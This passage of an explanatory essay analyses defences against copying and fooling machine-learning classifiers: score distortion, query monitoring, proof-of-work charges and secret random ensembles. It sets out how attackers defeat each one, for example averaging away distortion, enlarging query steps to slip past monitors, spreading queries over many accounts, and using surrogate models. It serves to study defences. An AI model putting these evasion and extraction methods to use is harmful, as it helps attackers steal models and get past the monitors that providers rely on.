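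An attack that uses a classifier's own weights can still do worse than one prepared on a surrogate. Papernot and colleagues trained another digit classifier to resist changes of up to 15% of the brightness range, then attacked it with changes of 30%. A standard attack using the target's weights succeeded 10% of the time, but the same attack prepared on a surrogate succeeded 39% of the time. The training had made the target's gradients misleading without removing its errors, while the surrogate's gradients were not misleading. Someone who tested the classifier only with the direct attack would have thought it much safer than it was.

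A mail provider should probably start this month's fixes with the tricks that spammers already use. But using simple tricks doesn't show that spammers find more elaborate attacks too expensive. Spammers who get through by misspelling a word have no reason to pay for 20,000 queries, and nobody will know whether they would until misspellings stop working. Attackers with enough at stake can change their methods quickly. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

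## Whether a defender can keep learning expensive

A limit on what attackers can learn lasts only as long as the provider enforces it. Providers can reveal less in each answer, watch for suspicious queries, require users to do some computation for each answer, or build secret random choices into the classifier. Researchers have tested all four, and most defences work much better against attackers who ignore them than against those who adapt, spread their queries over many accounts, or start from a public model.

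### Revealing less in each answer

Many services return a score for every class, such as 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox". The highest score determines the label, and the others show how close the decision was. For the linear spam filter, hiding the scores raised the number of queries needed to copy it from 1,001 to about 20,000. But some users need the scores, for example to send doubtful cases to a person, so researchers have looked for ways to distort the scores without changing the label.

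In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested seven such defences on image classifiers. In the stronger of their two types of attack, the attacker sent 50,000 public pictures to the target and trained a network of the same design on the answers. Some attackers also knew exactly how the defence distorted the scores. They could apply the distortion to many made-up lists of scores, keep the lists that produced the answer they had received, and average those to estimate the original scores.

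This averaging trick defeats most of the defences. One older defence distorts the scores to push the copy's training in a wrong direction. On a classifier for 256 kinds of object, it lowered the copy's accuracy from 83% to 66% when the attacker used the scores as given. When the attacker used the trick, the copy reached 82.8%.

Tang and colleagues' best defence gives many inputs the same answer. For each label, the service keeps an ordered list of representative answers. It replies to each query with the first representative within a fixed distance of the true scores, and if none is close enough, it adds the true scores to the list. The distance is the sum of the absolute changes to the scores, which can't exceed 2, and the main experiments capped it at 1. For the picture above, the service might return 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. An attacker can't tell which inputs in a group had which scores,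 however long it computes, because the answer doesn't contain that information.

The table gives the accuracy of the best copy that any of the tested attacks produced.

| Image collection | Target | Copy, full scores | Copy, labels only | Copy, grouped scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 (256 kinds of object) | 85.7% | 83.0% | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| CUB200 (200 kinds of bird) | 82.2% | 71.3% | 53.3% | 55.6% |
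| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 75.1% | 66.0% | 61.2% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 93.7% | 87.9% | 86.2% | 85.4% |

Neither defence reduces accuracy for honest users, since the labels stay the same. Grouped scores also remain useful for spotting inputs that belong to none of the classes. They reached at least 0.8 on this task when the cap was 0.75 or lower, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while labels alone are no better than guessing.

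The effect on the attacker depends on the number of classes. The copy of the bird classifier lost about 16 percentage points, but that of the ten-class classifier lost only 2.5. Tang and colleagues conclude that no defence that has to preserve the label can do much with so few classes, and a spam filter has only two. The losses may also matter little to an attacker who wants to evade the target, because a crude surrogate can be enough for that, as it was for Papernot and colleagues.

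Splitting queries among accounts doesn't help an attacker against this defence, provided that all accounts get the same answers. Tang and colleagues show why the answers need to be the same by testing a version that always used the nearest representative. As the list grew, 2,335 of 50,000 answers changed when the attacker repeated its queries. Averaging the old and new answers reduced the error in these recovered scores by about a third. If a provider kept a separate list for each account, an attacker with two accounts could probably gain information in the same way.

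The defence is more effective against attackers who lack suitable pictures. When attackers had to make their queries by altering 1,000 seed pictures, the best copy of the 256-class model fell from 63% to 43%.

### What distortion costs each side

Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, propose a way to compare how much a defence harms honest users with how much it harms attackers. The utility loss $U$ is the average squared difference between the answers a service gives and the model's true outputs. The privacy level is the squared error of the attacker's copy after $n$ queries, if the attacker uses its best available method and the model is the hardest in its class to copy. A good defence has a high privacy level for a given utility loss.

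Independent random noise does badly on this measure. Suppose a service adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every spam score. An honest user gets an error of about that size each time. An attacker who asks about the same message a hundred times and averages the answers reduces the error to 0.01. For linear regression, the privacy level falls in proportion to $U/n$, so the attacker can remove the noise by asking more questions.

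If the service instead adds the same error to every answer, averaging doesn't remove it, and the privacy level stays at about $U$. Wang and colleagues prove that no defence does better than this, up to a constant factor, against attackers who copy a model by averaging the answers nearest to each input. The copy is then about as wrong as the service itself, which makes it less valuable, but honest users get equally poor answers.

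A defender who knows the attacker's learning method can do better. Wang and colleagues consider an attacker who fits a polynomial and chooses its degree automatically, and they design errors that make the attacker choose too high a degree. The copy's error can then be many times the utility loss. But their algorithm needs all the queries before it can answer the first, and an attacker can send them one at a time or use a different learning method. If the defender doesn't know the method, noise that is correlated over long runs of queries slows the attacker down more than independent noise does, though the copy's error still shrinks towards zero as the number of queries grows.

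They also tried to protect a hate-speech detector trained on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Without a defence, 1,000 queries were enough to train a copy with 85% accuracy. At one cent per query or human label, the copy would cost $10, compared with more than $1,000 for the original labels. Randomly shuffling some of the scores hardly hindered the attacker. Their own defence worked much better. It multiplies the score of whichever class is most common among the queries by a fixed factor, then rescales the scores so that they add up to one. Copies trained on the altered scores put nearly every comment in the same class.

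This success probably depends on the attacker not adapting. The defence adds the same constant to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for every answer, and this is the quantity that made logistic regression so easy to copy. An attacker who suspects this can label a few dozen comments himself and move his copy's threshold until its labels match his.

### Watching for suspicious queries

Attackers who search for the border between two labels send many nearly identical inputs, and a provider can look for these. A stateful defence stores recent queries, and if a new query is too similar to a stored one, it rejects the query or closes the account. *Blacklight*, for example, rounds the brightness of the pixels, converts overlapping pieces of the image into short codes, and compares the codes of different images.

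Monitoring queries can be very effective against attackers who don't adapt. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) notes that Blacklight and similar defences have reduced the success of leading attacks to as little as 0%. In the malware experiments of *MalProtect* (2023), query attacks got past unprotected detectors more than 70% of the time on average. They still succeeded more than 60% of the time in most cases against earlier monitors, but at most about 18% of the time against the new one.

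The drawback is that honest users also send similar inputs. Hooda and colleagues study how the detection rate depends on the rate of false alarms. In their simplest model, ordinary inputs cluster around the points of a grid with spacing 1, and the monitor raises an alarm when two inputs round to the same grid point. The attacker starts from an ordinary input and adds random noise with standard deviation $\beta$ to each of its $d$ features. If $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate, the detection rate is at most

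$$1-(1-\alpha)\Bigl(1-\bigl(2\Phi(\tfrac{1}{2\beta})-1\bigr)^d\Bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. (The published formula is weaker, because it uses the probability that every feature moves far enough to change its rounded value, although one is enough to escape this monitor.)

With 1,000 features and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the bound allows a detection rate of 99.9% when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only about 0.1% when $\beta$ is 0.2. An attacker can therefore go almost undetected by doubling the size of its steps. Real monitors tolerate more than one changed feature, so they don't fail this abruptly. But when Hooda and colleagues tested two of them on collections of a million pictures, larger steps again meant more false alarms for the same detection rate. The attacker also learns less about the exact position of the border from larger steps, so the monitor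 may still slow the attack.

Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem for a large service. At 0.1%, a mail provider that handles 100 million honest messages a day would flag 100,000 of them. If it closed an account after a single alarm, it would soon lose many customers, but if it waited for several, an attacker could move to another account before reaching the limit.

Some monitors look for attempts to copy a model rather than evade it. Hooda and colleagues cite one that can force an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts to copy a single model. That might stop a student, but the campaigns against Claude used about 24,000 accounts. Tang and colleagues add that a monitor can detect an extractor only if its queries look different from those of honest users, and the attackers in their experiments sent ordinary photographs. An attacker who prepares everything on a public model and submits only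 the finished attack leaves the monitor even less evidence.

### Whether a monitor could give a proof

*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) examines what monitors of this kind could achieve in principle. A monitor is complete if honest users can use the model freely, and sound if it catches and stops anyone trying to reverse-engineer the model in time. If a monitor is both, an attacker has to send queries that resemble honest ones, so it learns roughly what it would from random examples. Suppose also that PAC learning is hard on average for models of this type, meaning that no fast algorithm can learn a typical one from random examples. Then the provider can prove that no fast attacker can copy the model.

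Vorobeychik and Li's copying theorem makes the hardness assumption doubtful for most trained classifiers. For the linear spam filter, even a perfect monitor would only force the attacker to send about a million random queries, in the worst case, instead of 20,000 chosen ones. For stronger protection, the provider would need a model that it could build but nobody could learn from ordinary inputs, for example because it contains a secret key.

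The paper's main theorem concerns monitors for models that a decision tree of polynomial size can compute. If such a monitor runs in polynomial time and satisfies a basic form of completeness, it can't be sound, assuming that a problem called learning parity with noise is very hard. This is a standard assumption in cryptography. In this problem, the solver must find a secret set of positions in a string of bits. The solver sees random strings, each with a statement about whether the bits in those positions contain an odd number of ones, but some of the statements are false.

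The attack in the proof works on every monitor of this type, and the attacker doesn't need to know the monitor's design or adjust queries to the answers. Here the limit on computing time helps the attacker, because a fast monitor can't distinguish the extractor from an honest user. The theorem doesn't cover linear filters with many features, because small decision trees generally can't compute them. A monitor can still catch attackers who use cruder methods, but if the theorem covers a model, its provider can't expect a proof that the monitor catches every attacker.

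### Charging for answers in computing time

A provider can also make every user do some computation before reading an answer. Dwork and Naor proposed this kind of requirement in 1993 to deter junk mail. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) applies it to model extraction.

A hash function scrambles its input into a fixed-length string of bits. The server sends the user a string of characters, and the user has to find an ending to add to it so that the hash of the whole string starts with $k$ zeros. The only known way is to keep trying endings, which takes $2^k$ attempts on average, while the server can check the solution with a single hash. This turns a limit on queries into a limit on computing time, since users can get as many answers as they are willing to do the computation for.

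If everyone got the same puzzles, honest users would spend as much computing time per answer as attackers. Dziedzic and colleagues therefore make the puzzles harder for users who seem to be learning more than usual. To estimate how much a user is learning, the provider divides its training data among 50 or 250 separate models and lets them vote on each query. The answer reveals little about the training data if nearly all the models agree, and more if they disagree. The provider adds up these estimates for each user and compares the total with what an honest user would have reached after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzles grows exponentially with the difference.

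These are the results for CIFAR-10, where the target's accuracy was 95.6%. The times are in seconds.

| Queries | Number | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures (honest user) | 9,000 | 148 | 182 | 65.7% |
| Ordinary pictures, plus as many unlabelled ones for training | 8,000 | 132 | 163 | 91.7% |
| Variants of a few ordinary pictures | 9,000 | 148 | 200 | 30.5% |
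| Pictures from another collection | 30,000 | 494 | 86,185 | 87.8% |
| Artificial pictures | 20 million | 322,000 | 2,950,000 | 87.2% |

An honest user waits 23% longer, well within the twofold increase that Dziedzic and colleagues would accept. An attacker who uses pictures from another collection needs 24 hours instead of eight minutes. But the best copy in the table came from an attacker with ordinary pictures, who was slowed about as much as an honest user. The defence can't distinguish this attacker from a customer, because their queries are the same. Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that an attacker might be unable to collect enough suitable pictures. This again assumes that data is scarce, which might hold for medical scans but not for mail.

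Papernot and colleagues used the attack with variants of a few pictures to fool commercial digit classifiers. On handwritten digits, the puzzles lengthened this attack from 74 to 91 seconds, and the copy reached 81% accuracy, higher than that of the surrogate that fooled MetaMind's classifier. The puzzles would hardly have hindered an attacker looking for a surrogate there, although on house numbers they made the same attack take nearly eight times as long.

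Even the large increases cost an attacker little money. If a processor core costs five cents an hour, 86,185 seconds cost $1.20 and the 34 days for the artificial pictures cost about $41. To make the 20,000 queries against the spam filter cost $1,000, the provider would have to require an hour of computing per message. Honest senders would have to do this computing too, unless the provider could tell them apart from attackers.

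A puzzle has no key that lets honest users skip the search, as a cipher's key does. The provider can therefore make the search longer for attackers than for honest users only to the extent that it can identify attackers by their queries.

An attacker can weaken even that by splitting the queries among accounts. In the experiment with digits, 10,000 unrelated pictures pushed one user's total about 2,700 units above that of an honest user. Spread evenly over 100 accounts, they would put each account only about 27 units above. With the growth rate that Dziedzic and colleagues chose, that would multiply the puzzle time by about 1.2. They argue that the provider could instead set the puzzle for each query by how much that query alone reveals, so that opening more accounts would gain the attacker nothing, but they leave testing this to future work. And an attacker who adapts a public model may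 need so few queries that the time each one takes hardly matters.

### Hiding random choices in the classifier

Vorobeychik and Li's defender switches between classifiers at random, so the amount it can hide is limited by how much those classifiers disagree. In *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (Shi, Hsu and Bishop, 2019), the defender instead makes secret random choices once, during training, and then keeps them.

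Suppose a classifier has to recognise ten kinds of picture. The defender tosses a coin for each kind to put it in group A or group B, and trains a network to predict which group a picture belongs to. The defender repeats this with new coin tosses for, say, 100 networks. Each kind of picture now has a secret code word of 100 letters. The code word for "cat" might be ABBAB..., because cats were in group A for the first network, group B for the second, and so on. To classify a picture, the defender collects the outputs of all 100 networks and finds the closest code word. If that code word differs from the outputs in fewer than 10 places, the defender returns its label. Otherwise the defender declines to answer.

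Two code words differ in about 50 places on average. To get a cat labeled as a dog, an attacker therefore has to change the answers of at least 30 or so of the right networks. The attacker sees only the final label and doesn't know the groups. As in Garg and colleagues' signature construction, declining to answer counts as a success for the defender.

Shi and colleagues reduce the security of this to a simpler problem, as cryptographers do, rather than proving it directly. The simpler problem has only one network. The attacker knows that cats are in group A and dogs in group B, but not where the other eight kinds are, and it can't send queries. It has to find an alteration to a given cat picture that changes the network's answer for nearly all possible groupings. The security assumption is that every permitted alteration fails for some noticeable fraction $\delta$ of the groupings.

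The reduction works because the training data and the training method are public. An attacker facing the single network could train the other 99 itself and run any successful attack on the resulting ensemble. By the theorem, the alteration it found would then also change the answer of the single network for nearly all groupings, contradicting the assumption. With $M$ networks and a tolerance of $rM$ errors, where $r<\delta/2$, an attack aimed at one particular wrong label succeeds with probability at most

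$$e^{-2M(\delta/2-r)^2}.$$

If every alteration fails for half of the groupings and the tolerance is 10%, the attacker's chance of success is about 1.1% for 100 networks and 0.012% for 200. Doubling the defender's work squares this chance, just as doubling the length of a key squares the chance of guessing it. No other defence in this section gains nearly as much from extra work.

The theorem covers attackers who choose all their queries before seeing any answers. In experiments, the ensemble also held up well against an attacker who trained a surrogate in ten rounds, using the answers from each round to choose the next queries. Shi and colleagues explicitly leave out attacks that adapt to tens of thousands of individual answers, such as a search along the border. Since every account gets the same answers, splitting queries across accounts doesn't weaken the defence, but it lets an attacker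 collect enough answers for such a search.

One step of the proof also looks too optimistic. It assumes that the networks' answers to a query are unrelated to the code words, and concludes that a single network almost never decides the label. But the answers for a picture of a cat are close to the code word for "cat". An attacker can choose a blurred cat that about 10% of the networks get wrong, so that the ensemble is close to declining to answer. A single network out of 100 then decides the result about one time in eight, and the answers reveal much more about the groups than the theorem allows.

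Shi and colleagues tested the assumption on CIFAR-10 and found that it held only in part. They altered pictures to fool an ordinary ten-class network, then applied the same alterations to 40 networks with random groupings of the classes. For most pairs of labels, the alterations failed often enough to support the assumption. But many pictures were misclassified as frogs under nearly every grouping. Shi and colleagues suspect that frogs look so different from the other classes that each network learns to recognise them separately, whichever group they are in.

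The method needs many classes. With only "spam" and "legitimate", there are no other classes to assign at random, so every useful network would learn the same task and the attacker would know what it was. Even with ten classes, an attacker who wants a cat classified as a dog faces only 256 possible groupings of the other eight. The attacker could train a network for each grouping and look for an alteration that fools nearly all of them. The published test didn't try this, although it would test the assumption more directly than using a single ordinary network. Keeping the groupings secret doesn't help if such an alteration exists, and it adds little if none exists, since a large ensemble then resists the attack mainly because its networks are hard to fool together.
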